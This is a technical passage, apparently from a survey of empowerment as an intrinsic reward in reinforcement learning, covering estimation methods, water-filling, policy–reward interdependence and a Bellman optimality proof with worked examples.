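Because each state's empowerment is calculated independently, an agent can calculate it for only the few states it might enter next. But the number of sequences still limits the horizon. The same paper studied a 5 by 5 grid with two food sources, in which the state also includes the agent's energy and its beliefs about where there is food, giving more than 90,000 combinations. With a horizon of five steps, each combination required about 50 updates over 3,125 sequences. The food sources were eight steps apart, and the agent settled near one of them. A horizon of ten would have reached the other, but the researchers ruled it out because 3,125 times as many sequences would have taken too much computation.

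Using a uniform source instead of optimising it can greatly underestimate empowerment. In Jung and colleagues' small world with an absorbing state, one state has an empowerment of 1 bit at every horizon, but a uniform source transmits only 0.19 bits at five steps. It is better to save computation by considering fewer action sequences. Jung and colleagues cite a method by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv that compresses and prunes the tree of sequences, which extends the horizon in discrete worlds more than tenfold with similar computation.

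Pruning sequences doesn't help when there are too many states. For example, there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels. Mohamed and Rezende conclude that an algorithm that enumerates states can't be used for large images. Restricting it to the tiny fraction of images that would appear in a real environment doesn't solve the problem. The algorithm still needs the probability of each image after each action sequence, and an agent with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice.

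### Continuous states: sampling the outcomes

In many physical systems the state consists of continuous quantities such as angles and speeds, so the sum over outcomes in D(a) becomes an integral, usually one without a closed-form solution. Jung and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo integration, which averages over random samples. They assume that each action sequence leads to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of outcomes with a known mean and variance. For each sequence, they draw 200 outcomes and average the logarithm of how much more likely each one is under that sequence than under the source as a whole. The Blahut–Arimoto updates then proceed as before.

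The method computes the probability of every sample under every sequence, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of sequences. Five actions and three steps give 125 sequences and about 3 million probabilities per state. In a talk on the method, Jung listed continuous actions and larger numbers of sequences as open technical questions.

The method also needs noise. In a noiseless simulation, different action sequences nearly always end at slightly different points, so they all count as distinct and every state gets the maximum empowerment. Jung and colleagues therefore add artificial noise, which can be interpreted as limited precision in the sensors or motors. The noise must be strong enough to blur these slight differences but weak enough to keep larger ones distinguishable. The researchers chose the noise, the horizon and the time step for each system by trial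 and error. Although empowerment needs no task-specific reward, choosing these settings still takes some knowledge of the system.

They tested the method on three simulated machines, and each time the agent simply took the action whose next state had the highest empowerment.

- **Pendulum.** The motor was too weak to lift the pole directly. With a horizon of three steps, the agent swung the pole back and forth to gain energy, then raised it and kept it balanced. Its movements were close to those of a controller optimised for exactly this task.
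- **Bicycle.** A fallen bicycle stays down whatever the rider does, so its empowerment is zero. The agent kept the bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of initial angles and tilting speeds. In one case it fell because of sampling error, and a run with more samples corrected this.
- **Acrobot.** This is a two-part arm with a motor only at the middle joint, like a gymnast who can bend only at the hips. The agent swung it up and balanced it in a handstand. One of its three actions, however, was a balancing controller that the researchers had designed for the handstand position. The result therefore shows that empowerment can find the handstand and select the right controller there, not that it can discover how to balance.

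Jung and colleagues also ran the pendulum without giving the agent the dynamics. The agent fitted Gaussian processes, regression models that predict both a mean and an uncertainty, to the transitions it had seen. If a prediction was uncertain, the agent raised that state's empowerment score towards the maximum, which encouraged it to explore. Its behaviour settled after 3 episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard algorithm that also learns a model, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the state space. This was partly because RMAX modelled the state space as a grid and had to visit the cells one by one. RMAX also had to learn the task's cost function. It eventually achieved somewhat lower costs than the empowerment agent.

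### Continuous actions: noise and a limit

Motors can usually apply any force within a range, so a finite list of actions is only an approximation. But with continuous actions, the capacity can be infinite. Suppose an agent can shift its position by any amount. If the shift is exact, every real number is a different message, and a single action can carry unlimited information. If there is noise but no limit on the size of the shift, the agent can space its options so far apart that their outcomes are almost never mistaken for one another. A finite capacity therefore requires both noise and a limit on the actions. Mohamed and Rezende note that the variance of a Gaussian source can diverge without a constraint, and they prevent this by capping its entropy.

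For Gaussian noise and a limit on the average squared size of the action, the capacity has a closed form:

C = ½ log₂ (1 + signal/noise)

Here the signal is the variance that the actions add to the outcome, and the noise is the variance that remains once the action is known. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so the best source is Gaussian too. The formula is the entropy of an outcome with variance signal + noise, minus the entropy of the noise.

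A ratio of 15 gives ½ log₂ 16, or 2 bits. The standard deviation of the outcomes is then four times that of the noise, which is roughly like having four distinguishable positions to choose from. A third bit requires a ratio of 63, so stronger motors bring diminishing returns.

*Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) replaces both the list of actions and the sampling with Gaussians. The source is a neural network that outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over actions. Variance propagation passes these through the dynamics model to give a Gaussian approximation to the overall distribution of outcomes. The divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula, which replaces Monte Carlo integration, and the method adjusts the source to increase the result.

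Approximating the true outcome distribution with a Gaussian can overstate how much information a given source transmits, because the approximation error adds to the average divergence. A single Gaussian source also can't represent a choice between two separate groups of actions, such as pushing hard left or hard right. Karl and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum with known dynamics. Empowerment was highest with the pole upright and motionless, as in the earlier results. They presented this as a simple first experiment and left learned dynamics and high-dimensional robots to future work.

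### Several directions and water-filling

A robot can usually influence several quantities at once, some more easily than others. The linear-Gaussian channel describes this situation as

s′ = G(s) a + noise

The vector a contains all the actions in a sequence, and the matrix G(s) describes how strongly each one affects each part of the outcome. G may depend on the starting state in any way, but the effect of the actions from that state must be linear.

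*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* calculates G for a pendulum given three successive pushes. The earliest push has the most time to change the angle, while the last changes only the speed. Gravity amplifies the earliest push's effect on the final speed near the upright position and counteracts it near the bottom. This helps explain why empowerment is highest at the top.

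A standard matrix operation, the singular value decomposition, splits G into independent directions. Each direction i is a Gaussian channel of its own with a gain σᵢ, and the agent has to divide a total power P among them. If the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction, the capacity is

C = max Σ ½ log₂ (1 + σᵢ² pᵢ), with Σ pᵢ = P

The best division of power sets pᵢ to ν − 1/σᵢ² where that is positive and to zero otherwise, with the constant ν chosen so that the powers add up to P. (The paper prints σᵢ instead of σᵢ², which is correct only if σᵢ denotes the squared singular value.)

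This solution is called water-filling because it works like pouring an amount P of water into a tank with an uneven floor. The floor's height in direction i is 1/σᵢ², so it is low where the agent has strong control, and the water's depth in each direction is the power to use there. For example, if two directions have floors at heights 1 and 4, a total power of 3 all goes to the first direction and gives 1 bit, whereas an even split would give 0.89 bits. A total power of 27 raises the water to height 16, so the depths are 15 and 12, and the two directions contribute 2 bits and 1 bit.

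The calculation does not need to enumerate action sequences, because each sequence is now a single vector. A longer horizon lengthens the vector instead of multiplying the number of sequences to enumerate.

### Fitting a linear channel to images

Few systems respond linearly to long action sequences, and images almost never do. Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, therefore look for a representation in which the response is linear. One neural network compresses the image into a short vector, another compresses the action sequence, and a third outputs the matrix G for the current image. They train the networks together to reconstruct the images and actions, and to predict the compressed future image from the product of G and the compressed actions. Water-filling on G then gives the empowerment.

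In the main test, the agent saw a pendulum only as pairs of 64 by 64 images, which made its speed visible. The resulting map of empowerment resembled one calculated from the true equations. An agent with this empowerment value as its only reward learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it. In another test, an agent could reach a goal through a short, narrow tunnel or a longer, wider one. Empowerment was lower in the narrow tunnel, and the agent preferred the wide one more strongly when empowerment had more weight in the reward.

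The revised version of this work, *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, compared the linear-Gaussian method with two that train neural decoders, one by Mohamed and Rezende and a later one by Karl and others. All three guided a ball to the centre of a box, but only the linear-Gaussian method consistently balanced the pendulum. Its estimates also varied less across ten training runs. On a cart with a pole, empowerment led to about the same final performance as rewards written for the task. The largest test was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a horizon of 64 steps. The trained policy kept the robot standing, while a random policy, which is a weak baseline, let it fall.

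The estimator is unbiased, as the paper describes it, only if the learned channel really is linear with the assumed noise. Training fits only the average effect of the actions, not how noisy the results are. Suppose a robot crosses from a dry floor onto ice, where its actions have the same average effect but the noise variance is five times as high. If the signal-to-noise ratio was 15 on the dry floor, it is 3 on the ice, and the true capacity drops from 2 bits to 1. A method that assumes the same noise everywhere would still assign 2 bits to both. The test systems were nearly deterministic, so they would not have revealed this error.

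## Why do the policy and the reward depend on each other?

Most agents have to estimate empowerment while they learn, often from their own actions. A change in the policy then changes the reward, which in turn changes the policy. An agent that knows the dynamics of a small world can avoid this by computing the empowerment of every state before it acts. The rewards are then fixed, and training a policy on them is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

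The policy and the reward depend on each other in three ways. First, empowerment is defined as a maximum, so an agent has to solve one optimisation problem to compute the reward for another. Second, some methods reward the agent for the information that its own behaviour transmits, so the reward formula includes the behaviour policy. Third, an agent that learns from experience gathers its data with the policy it is training, so its behaviour determines where its estimates are accurate.

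### Two rewards from one quantity

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, distinguish two ways to train a policy with empowerment. One is to pay the agent the empowerment of each state that it visits:

r = E(s)

The behaviour policy does not appear in E(s), so an agent can finish the search over source distributions first and train its behaviour policy afterwards. Mohamed and Rezende, for example, train the behaviour policy on the empowerment values with a standard algorithm such as Q-learning. The same order works when E(s) is added to a task reward, because the sum is still a fixed function of the state and the action.

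The other way is to pay the agent for the information it actually transmits at each step:

r = log₂ [ p(a | s, s′) / π(a | s) ]

Here p(a | s, s′) is the probability that an exact decoder assigns to the action the agent took. The reward for a single step is negative when the next state makes that action less likely than it was beforehand. The average reward over actions and outcomes equals the effective empowerment of π in state s.

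Both parts of the ratio change with the policy. The denominator is the policy itself, and the numerator depends on it through Bayes' rule, since an action the agent takes often is a more likely explanation for what happened. Sometimes the two changes cancel. Suppose two buttons do the same thing and the agent presses the first 90% of the time. The decoder then also gives the first button a probability of 90%, so the ratio is 1 and the reward is 0. If the agent switches to pressing them equally often, the decoder's estimate also moves to 50%, and the reward stays at 0.

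Bayes' rule also gives a second form of the same reward, which shows what is left after this cancellation:

r = log₂ [ p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s) ]

The new numerator depends only on the dynamics. The denominator is how often the current policy produces the next state s′ from s, and the reward now depends on π only through this term. The reward is therefore highest when the agent's action is likely to lead to an outcome that its policy rarely produces. Once the agent pursues that outcome regularly, the denominator grows and the reward falls.

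*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) defines a reward as intrinsic if it depends on the policy or on the transition probabilities, so that it can change as the agent improves its policy or learns about the environment. Both rewards above fit this definition, but E(s) changes only as the agent learns the dynamics. The reward for transmitted information keeps changing with the policy even if the agent knows the dynamics perfectly.

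### What goes wrong with a frozen reward

Suppose two actions lead to two different states, and the agent takes the first action 90% of the time and the second 10%. The decoder is always right, so the numerator p(a | s, s′) is 1 and the rewards are

action 1: log₂ (1/0.9) = 0.15 bits

action 2: log₂ (1/0.1) = 3.32 bits

The policy transmits 0.47 bits on average, compared with a capacity of 1 bit. It would transmit more if it took action 2 more often, and the rewards correctly encourage this.

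A standard algorithm that treats these two numbers as fixed will find a policy that always takes action 2 and expects 3.32 bits at every step. But an agent that always does the same thing transmits nothing. The probability of action 2 is now 1, so its recomputed reward is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. If the new policy still takes action 1 in 1% of cases, for example because of random exploration, action 1 now has the higher reward, 6.64 bits compared with 0.01 for action 2. Another round of training makes the agent take action 1 nearly always, and the next round reverses the preference again, so the policy skips the best solution, (0.5, 0.5), every time.

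No other pair of fixed rewards would solve the problem. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that every fixed reward has at least one optimal deterministic policy. For some objectives, such as entropy, no deterministic policy is optimal, so a fixed reward cannot express them. In the example, the best policy gives both actions a reward of 1 bit. If the algorithm freezes the rewards there, always taking action 1 also earns 1 bit per step, although it transmits nothing. The algorithm would therefore neither gain nor lose reward by switching to it.

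Zahavy and colleagues show that an algorithm can still use frozen rewards if it computes each new reward from the average of all the policies so far. In the example, the first policy was (0.9, 0.1) and the second was (0, 1), so their average is (0.45, 0.55). Action 1 is now slightly rarer, so it has the higher reward and the third policy always takes it. The average moves to (0.63, 0.37), then to (0.475, 0.525), with smaller and smaller swings as it approaches (0.5, 0.5). In a world with many states, the algorithm averages how often the policies visit each state and take each action there, rather than the action probabilities.

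This method is guaranteed to converge if the objective is concave in those frequencies, meaning that a mixture of two policies never scores below the average of their scores. After K rounds, the gap to the best achievable value is then at most proportional to 1/√K. The discounted sum of one-step effective empowerment is concave for the same reason that mutual information is concave in the source. Objectives for learning diverse skills are convex, because the agent also changes the channel. For objectives that are not concave, the method gives bounds on the best achievable value, but not necessarily a policy that achieves it.

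### Why small steps are safe

The frozen rewards in the example gave the right direction for changing the policy but the wrong distance. The direction is right whenever the decoder is exact, because the gradient with the reward held fixed then equals the true gradient of the transmitted information. A small enough step in that direction therefore always increases the transmitted information.

To see why, consider a single state and write the average reward as in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm:

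F(π, q) = Σ π(a) p(s′ | s, a) [ log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a) ]

Suppose each probability π(a) changes by a small amount dπ(a), and the decoder q adjusts to remain exact. F changes because the agent takes the actions with different frequencies, because log₂ π(a) changes, and because log₂ q(a | s, s′) changes. An algorithm that freezes the reward accounts only for the new frequencies.

It loses nothing by ignoring the other two effects, because each of them averages to zero. A small change in log π(a) is dπ(a)/π(a), leaving out the constant factor for base 2. Its average over the agent's actions is

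Σ π(a) × dπ(a)/π(a) = Σ dπ(a) = 0

because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The same reasoning applies to the decoder. Among all the occasions on which the agent reaches a particular s′, it took each action with probability p(a | s, s′), which is exactly what the decoder assigns. The average change in log q is therefore Σ q × dq/q = Σ dq, which is also zero. What remains is

change in F = Σ dπ(a) r(a)

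where r(a) is the average frozen reward for action a. This is an envelope argument, so called after the envelope theorem in optimisation. The exact decoder already maximises F for the current policy, so a small adjustment to it has no first-order effect.

In the example, moving probability from action 1 to action 2 raises the average frozen reward at a rate of 3.32 − 0.15 = 3.17 bits per unit of probability. The information this policy transmits is the entropy of its choice, whose slope at (0.9, 0.1) is log₂ (0.9/0.1), also 3.17. The two agree at the starting point and separate as the step gets longer:

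| New policy | Information predicted by the frozen rewards | Information transmitted |
|---|---|---|
| (0.89, 0.11) | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| (0.80, 0.20) | 0.79 bits | 0.72 bits |
| (0.50, 0.50) | 1.74 bits | 1.00 bit |
| (0.10, 0.90) | 3.00 bits | 0.47 bits |
| (0, 1) | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |

The difference between the two columns is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old distribution of outcomes to the new one. This divergence is never negative, so frozen rewards never underestimate what a new policy will transmit. For small steps, it grows roughly with the square of the step size, so halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter.

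This also explains why the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is stable even though it uses the same frozen rewards. Its update maximises the average frozen reward minus the divergence of the new source from the old one. This penalty is at least as large as the error in the prediction, so the update can never reduce the information. In the example, maximising the average frozen reward without the penalty would change the source to (0, 1). The Blahut–Arimoto update instead multiplies 0.9 by 2^0.15 and 0.1 by 2^3.32. Both products are 1, so rescaling gives (0.5, 0.5), the optimum, after a single update.

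The argument also holds for policies that visit many states, because the two ignored effects average to zero separately in each state, however often the agent visits it. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) describes how to use this for a broad class of objectives. The agent runs a few trajectories with its current policy, computes the current reward from them, and then takes an ordinary policy-gradient step with the same trajectories, so recomputing the reward is the only addition to the standard method. According to *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), the reward in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), an early method for learning skills, follows from the policy gradient theorem in the same way.

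This result holds only if the step is small and the decoder is exact for the current policy. If the decoder is out of date, the gradient with the reward held fixed is still the gradient of F for that decoder, but F is then only a lower bound on the information. When the bound is loose, a step that raises F can lower the information. The two effects also cancel only on average, so a gradient estimated from a few trajectories is still noisy.

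### A hub and three side rooms

Even with unlimited computation and an exact decoder, the two rewards lead to different behaviour, as they do for the robot on the hill. A small constructed example shows how large the difference can be.

A hub connects to three side rooms. At the hub, the agent can stay or enter any of the rooms. In a room, it can stay or return to the hub. Every action succeeds, and no two actions from the same place have the same result. One-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 4, or 2 bits, at the hub and log₂ 2, or 1 bit, in each room.

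If the reward is E(s), the best policy is to go to the hub and stay there, because the agent earns 2 bits at every step there, the maximum in this world. But under this policy the agent's actions transmit no information, because anyone who knows the policy already knows what the agent will do next.

If the reward is transmitted information, the agent has to keep making unpredictable choices. The obvious candidate is to choose uniformly among the available actions, which transmits the full 2 bits at the hub and the full 1 bit in a room. This agent leaves the hub three quarters of the time and leaves a room half the time, so in the long run it spends 40% of its time at the hub and 60% in the rooms. On average it transmits

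0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.40 bits per step.

The agent could transmit more by giving up a little information at each step to spend more time at the hub. Counting paths gives the best balance. The decoder is always right in this world, so the transmitted information is the entropy of the agent's choices. Over a long run, this adds up to the entropy of the agent's whole path, which is greatest when all paths of the same length are equally likely.

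Let h be the number of paths of some length that start at the hub, and r the number that start in a given room. A path from the hub that is one step longer begins by staying or by entering one of three rooms, so there are h + 3r of them. A longer path from a room begins by staying or by returning, which gives h + r. For long paths, both numbers grow by the same factor λ at each step:

λh = h + 3r

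λr = h + r

Let x be the ratio h/r. Dividing both equations by r gives λx = x + 3 and λ = x + 1. Together they require x(x + 1) = x + 3, so x² = 3 and λ = 1 + √3, or about 2.73. The number of possible paths multiplies by 2.73 with every step, and the best joint policy transmits

log₂ (1 + √3) = 1.45 bits per step.

To make all paths equally likely, the agent must choose each action in proportion to the number of paths that continue from its destination. Over long horizons, this number is √3 times as large for the hub as for a room, so the policy is not uniform in any state. At the hub, the agent stays with probability √3/(√3 + 3), or 37%, and enters each room with probability 21%. In a room, it returns to the hub 63% of the time and stays 37% of the time.

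| Policy | Time at the hub | Average E(s) per step | Information transmitted per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the hub | 100% | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Choose uniformly | 40% | 1.40 bits | 1.40 bits |
| Best joint policy | 50% | 1.50 bits | 1.45 bits |

The best joint policy transmits about 1.95 bits at the hub instead of 2, and 0.95 bits in a room instead of 1, but it spends half its time at the hub instead of 40%. These are long-run averages, which correspond to a discount factor γ close to 1. With γ = 0.9, the policy is slightly closer to uniform. As γ approaches 0, it becomes fully uniform, because future rewards no longer count.

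A longer horizon doesn't make the two rewards agree. With two steps, the agent can reach all four places from anywhere, so E(s) is 2 bits in every state and every policy earns the same reward, including those that transmit no information. The rewards agree in part, since the best joint policy also favours the hub, but they differ in what the agent does there.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues observed the same contrast in larger worlds when they compared agents that move greedily towards high empowerment with agents that maximise the entropy of their future paths of actions and states. If each action leads with certainty to a different outcome, as in the hub example, an agent that maximises the entropy of its actions also transmits the most information. In a grid of four rooms with food in the corners, the empowerment agents moved back and forth between the middle of a room and a food source,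 while the path-entropy agents roamed through all four rooms. In a task with a pole attached to a cart, the empowerment agents kept the pole nearly upright, while the path-entropy agents swung it from side to side. The empowerment agents' paths were highly predictable, and the little randomness that remained came from errors in estimating empowerment.

### How the policy affects its own data

So far the decoder has been exact. In practice, an agent usually fits its decoder, or a model of the dynamics, to transitions it has experienced, and the behaviour policy determines which transitions those are. This affects both rewards, because estimating E(s) also requires data about what the agent's actions do in s.

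In the earlier example of two actions with distinct outcomes, suppose the agent has tried action 2 so rarely that its decoder hasn't learned to recognise the result. Whatever the outcome, the decoder assigns a probability of 95% to action 1. The policy is still (0.9, 0.1), so the estimated rewards are log₂ (0.95/0.9) = 0.08 bits for action 1 and log₂ (0.05/0.1) = −1 bit for action 2. The correct values are 0.15 and 3.32 bits. The agent now has a reason to take action 2 even less often, which leaves the decoder with even fewer examples to learn from, so the error can persist.

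Gregor and colleagues ran into this problem with skills. Their agent picks one of 30 skills at random, carries it out, and receives a reward that depends on how well the decoder can identify the skill from the final state. If the decoder gives the correct skill a probability of 1, the reward is log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. If the agent reaches an unfamiliar state and the decoder gives every skill a probability of 1/30, the reward is 0. If the decoder gives the correct skill a probability of only 0.001, the reward is about −5 bits. The agent ought to visit new states because they might be the start of new skills, but the low reward teaches it to avoid them. Gregor and colleagues observed that their algorithm represented the available skills well in familiar regions but seemed not to expand into new ones.

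They also conclude that an agent should aim for the states where it expects to have the most control after learning, rather than those where it has the most control with its present abilities. Potential empowerment is by definition highest where the agent could learn to have the most control, but an estimate based on what the agent can already do tends to be too low where it has practised least. An estimate can also be deliberately too high, as it was for Jung and colleagues' pendulum agent, which scored uncertain states highly and so sought them out.

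Old data causes a different problem. Many algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, so the agent needs less new experience. But those transitions come from earlier policies, so the proportions of actions in them are wrong for a decoder that should match the current policy. Leibfried and colleagues therefore draw new actions from the current policy and predict their outcomes with a learned model of the dynamics. This corrects the proportions, but it provides no information about places the agent has never been, because the model itself learns from the buffer.

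An experiment in *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much the choice of data can matter. The researchers trained a set of skills to estimate empowerment and a second policy to seek out states where the estimate is high. In each episode, the second policy acted first and a randomly chosen skill took over from wherever it ended up, so the skills got practice in the states that the second policy preferred. With this arrangement, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk to the centre of its arena, and a gripper learned to move close to a set of blocks. When the researchers trained the skills and the second policy separately, the skills still worked from the starting position, but the second policy did not reach the centre of the arena and reached the blocks only some of the time.

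### When the reward is someone else's empowerment

The policy and the reward also depend on each other when an assistant, such as a household robot, is rewarded for the empowerment of the person it is helping. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define the person's channel as the environment with the assistant's actions averaged out according to the assistant's policy. The policy is therefore part of the channel, so changing it can change the person's empowerment in a state even if nothing else changes. For example, suppose a person can turn a lamp on or off, and the assistant sometimes reverses the choice. If the assistant never interferes, the person's empowerment is 1 bit. If it reverses the choice a quarter of the time, empowerment falls to 0.19 bits, and if it does so half the time, empowerment is zero. An assistant that is still exploring at random therefore lowers the quantity it is trying to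 measure. If it reverses every choice, empowerment returns to 1 bit, because the person's action can again be inferred exactly from the lamp. The maximum in the definition ranges over everything the person could do, so this reward does not measure whether the person, who may not know about the reversal, gets the light they wanted.

### Four kinds of remedy

Researchers have dealt with these dependencies in four main ways, and many systems combine several of them.

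One approach is to solve for the policy and the decoder together. Leibfried and colleagues do this by running Blahut–Arimoto updates inside value iteration, and they prove that this converges when the dynamics are known. In the hub example, it would find the policy that transmits 1.45 bits, given a discount factor close to 1. Their version for robots replaces the exact calculation with neural networks and takes one gradient step on each network after every interaction, so the convergence proof no longer applies.

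One approach is to alternate between training the policy with the reward fixed and updating the reward with the policy fixed. Gregor and colleagues turned to this after their original algorithm, which worked with simple linear models, failed with neural networks. They suspected that one cause was a reward that is "noisy and changing as the agent learns". With alternation, training succeeded for a small number of skills, but only some runs worked for a continuous range of skills. As the two-action example shows, the policy must not change too much before the next reward update, unless the algorithm averages over past policies as Zahavy and colleagues do.

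One way to simplify the problem is to fix the source, so that the agent always picks its skill uniformly at random. The denominator of the reward is then a constant. Ji and colleagues prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that this loses no generality if the skill labels are continuous, because the policy can assign more of the labels to the behaviour it needs more often. With a finite set of labels, the match may be only approximate. In the earlier example of a noisy choice between two actions, the best source was (0.6, 0.4). Five equally likely labels can reproduce it exactly, with three for the first action and two for the second. With two labels, the closest match is (0.5, 0.5), which transmits 0.311 bits instead of 0.322. Even with a fixed source, the decoder still has to keep up with skills that change during training.

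An agent can also estimate E(s) in advance, then freeze the estimate and use it as a fixed reward. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) does this with a dataset of transitions already collected by an unknown policy. The method trains skills and a model of where they lead without interacting with the environment, and later uses the resulting estimate to guide exploration. Because the dataset is fixed, the agent's behaviour can't distort it or fill its gaps. A penalty also keeps the skills close to actions that appear in the data.

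It also matters which quantity the agent freezes. The two-action example went wrong because the algorithm froze the reward for transmitted information, whereas a frozen E(s) remains valid however the policy changes. But an estimate of E(s) based on immature skills can be far too low. Garg and colleagues warn that the information transmitted by a current policy can be a very weak bound on the maximum. In one of Gregor and colleagues' experiments, an agent on a 6 by 6 grid with three movable blocks first learned to reach different cells, and only later to push the blocks. As it learned, its estimate of its own empowerment rose to about 10 bits, or roughly 1,200 distinguishable states. If the agent had frozen the estimate before it learned to push, the reward would not have reflected its ability to move the blocks.

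## Can the policy and its empowerment reward be optimised together exactly?

They can in a small world whose dynamics the agent knows, if the reward counts information one step at a time. Leibfried and colleagues proved this for a reward that combines transmitted information with an ordinary task reward. Their algorithm computes the best achievable value of every state to any accuracy. The proof does not cover the neural-network versions, which had mixed results on simulated robots.

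### One objective for both rewards

The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of

α R(s, a) + β log [ p(a | s, s′) / π(a | s) ]

R(s, a) is the task reward, the second term is the reward for transmitted information, and the weights α and β set the balance between the two. The logarithm is natural, so the information is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

Ordinary value iteration needs rewards that stay the same while the policy improves, but p(a | s, s′) changes with π. Leibfried and colleagues therefore replace it with a free decoder q and maximise over the policy and the decoder together:

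V(s) = max over π, q of Σ π(a | s) { α R(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ β log (q(a | s, s′) / π(a | s)) + γ V(s′) ] }

This does not change the solution, because the best decoder for any policy is the exact one.

A Bellman equation works here because the information term for state s depends only on the action probabilities in s. The agent's behaviour in other states affects the value of s only through V(s′). With α = 0, the objective is a sum of one-step terms, unlike n-step empowerment, and is a discounted version of the directed information from actions to states.

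### From a fixed policy to the best one

The proof begins with a policy and a decoder that do not change. Each state then has a fixed average reward per visit, and the values solve an ordinary linear equation with discounting, which has exactly one solution. (The decoder must not give zero probability to an action that the agent actually took, because the logarithm would then be minus infinity.)

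The next step is to hold the values V(s′) on the right-hand side fixed and find the best π and q for a single state. This is the capacity calculation with a payment attached to each action, namely its task reward plus the discounted value of where it leads. The payments depend on neither π nor q, so the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm still works. The decoder update is Bayes' rule, as before, and the policy update becomes

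π(a | s) ∝ exp { (α/β) R(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ log q(a | s, s′) + (γ/β) V(s′) ] }

If the policy starts uniform over |A| actions, the shortfall after M updates is at most β ln |A| / M. Once the updates converge, the new V(s) is β times the logarithm of the sum of these exponentials over all actions.

An outer loop repeats this calculation for every state, using the latest values each time. If two sets of values differ by at most 1 in any state, then for any given policy and decoder the right-hand sides of the Bellman equation differ by at most γ, because the task reward and the information are the same in both. The maxima over policies and decoders therefore also differ by at most γ. This means that each outer update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the loop converges to the only set of values that satisfies the equation. Leibfried and colleagues show that these are also the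 highest values that any pair of policy and decoder can reach.

More than one pair of policy and decoder can achieve the unique optimal state values. If two buttons do the same thing and earn the same task reward, every way of splitting probability between them is equally good. The inner loop keeps whatever split it starts with, so two runs can end with different policies and decoders but the same state values.

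### How many updates it takes

If all values start at zero, the largest error after i outer updates is at most

γⁱ η / (1 − γ), with η = α max |R| + β ln |A|

The largest value any state could have is η / (1 − γ). For example, with four actions, α = 0, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is 13.9 nats. Reducing the error to at most 0.01 nats then takes 69 outer updates. With γ = 0.99 it takes 949, because each update removes only 1% of the remaining error.

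These numbers assume that the inner loop converges every time. If it stops early, its shortfalls can add up over the outer updates, at worst to the largest single shortfall divided by 1 − γ. In the same example, keeping this extra error below 0.01 nats would take up to 1,387 inner updates per state, according to the worst-case bound.

With |S| states, the total cost is proportional to

i × M × |S|² × |A|

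Computation grows linearly with the number of actions, rather than exponentially with the number of steps as in the n-step calculation. It still grows with the square of the number of states, and the agent must know the environment's dynamics.

Leibfried and colleagues ran the algorithm on a 16 by 16 grid where the agent could move in eight directions or stay put. With α = 0, states in open areas had high values, and corners and dead ends had low ones. Empowerment over long action sequences would have produced a similar map, but one of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers still asked how much is lost by considering only one-step empowerment. One difference from the multi-step version is that a sum of one-step terms rewards the agent for distinguishable routes, even if they all end in the same place.

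### When the task pays for staying in a small room

The hub with three side rooms shows how the two rewards compete. Suppose that one room, where the agent can transmit at most 1 bit per step instead of the hub's 2, now pays a task reward of 1 for every step in which the agent chooses to stay there. Solving the Bellman equation with γ = 0.9 gives these long-run averages:

| Weights | Time in the paid room | Task reward per step | Information per step |
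|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| α = 1, β = 0.5 | 96% | 0.94 | 0.21 bits |
| α = 1, β = 1 | 58% | 0.45 | 1.10 bits |
| α = 0, β = 1 | 17% | 0.06 | 1.45 bits |

The algorithm finds the exact optimum in every row, but with equal weights even the optimal policy gives up more than half of the task reward, because task reward and empowerment conflict in the objective itself.

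Leibfried and colleagues propose a second objective, in which the agent first learns about empowerment and then receives it as a bonus. They solve the Bellman equation with α = 0, record how much information the resulting policy transmits in each state, and add β times this amount to the task reward. The recorded amount is slightly lower than the state's empowerment, for example 1.96 bits instead of 2 at the hub. The bonus is then fixed, so the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which always has a deterministic optimal policy.

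As a result, the best policy under the bonus earns either all of the task reward or none of it. With α = β = 1, it goes to the rewarded room and stays there, but with β = 2, it stays at the hub. The joint objective instead leads to the compromises in the table.

In a second grid world by Leibfried and colleagues, empowerment naturally conflicts with the task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can influence nothing. With α = 0, the goal therefore has one of the lowest values on the map, even though the task is to reach it.

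### Known methods as special cases

The same equation gives several established methods, depending on the decoder's inputs and whether the algorithm optimises the decoder. For example, if q no longer depends on s′, it can only predict the action beforehand, not infer it from its result. The average of log (q/π) is then the negative KL divergence of the policy from that prediction. This is never positive, so the information term becomes a penalty instead of a reward.

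If q gives every action the same probability, this penalty equals ln |A| minus the entropy of the policy. Entropy-regularised learning minimises this penalty by making the agent act as randomly as the task allows. The best-known algorithm of this kind is soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for training simulated robots.

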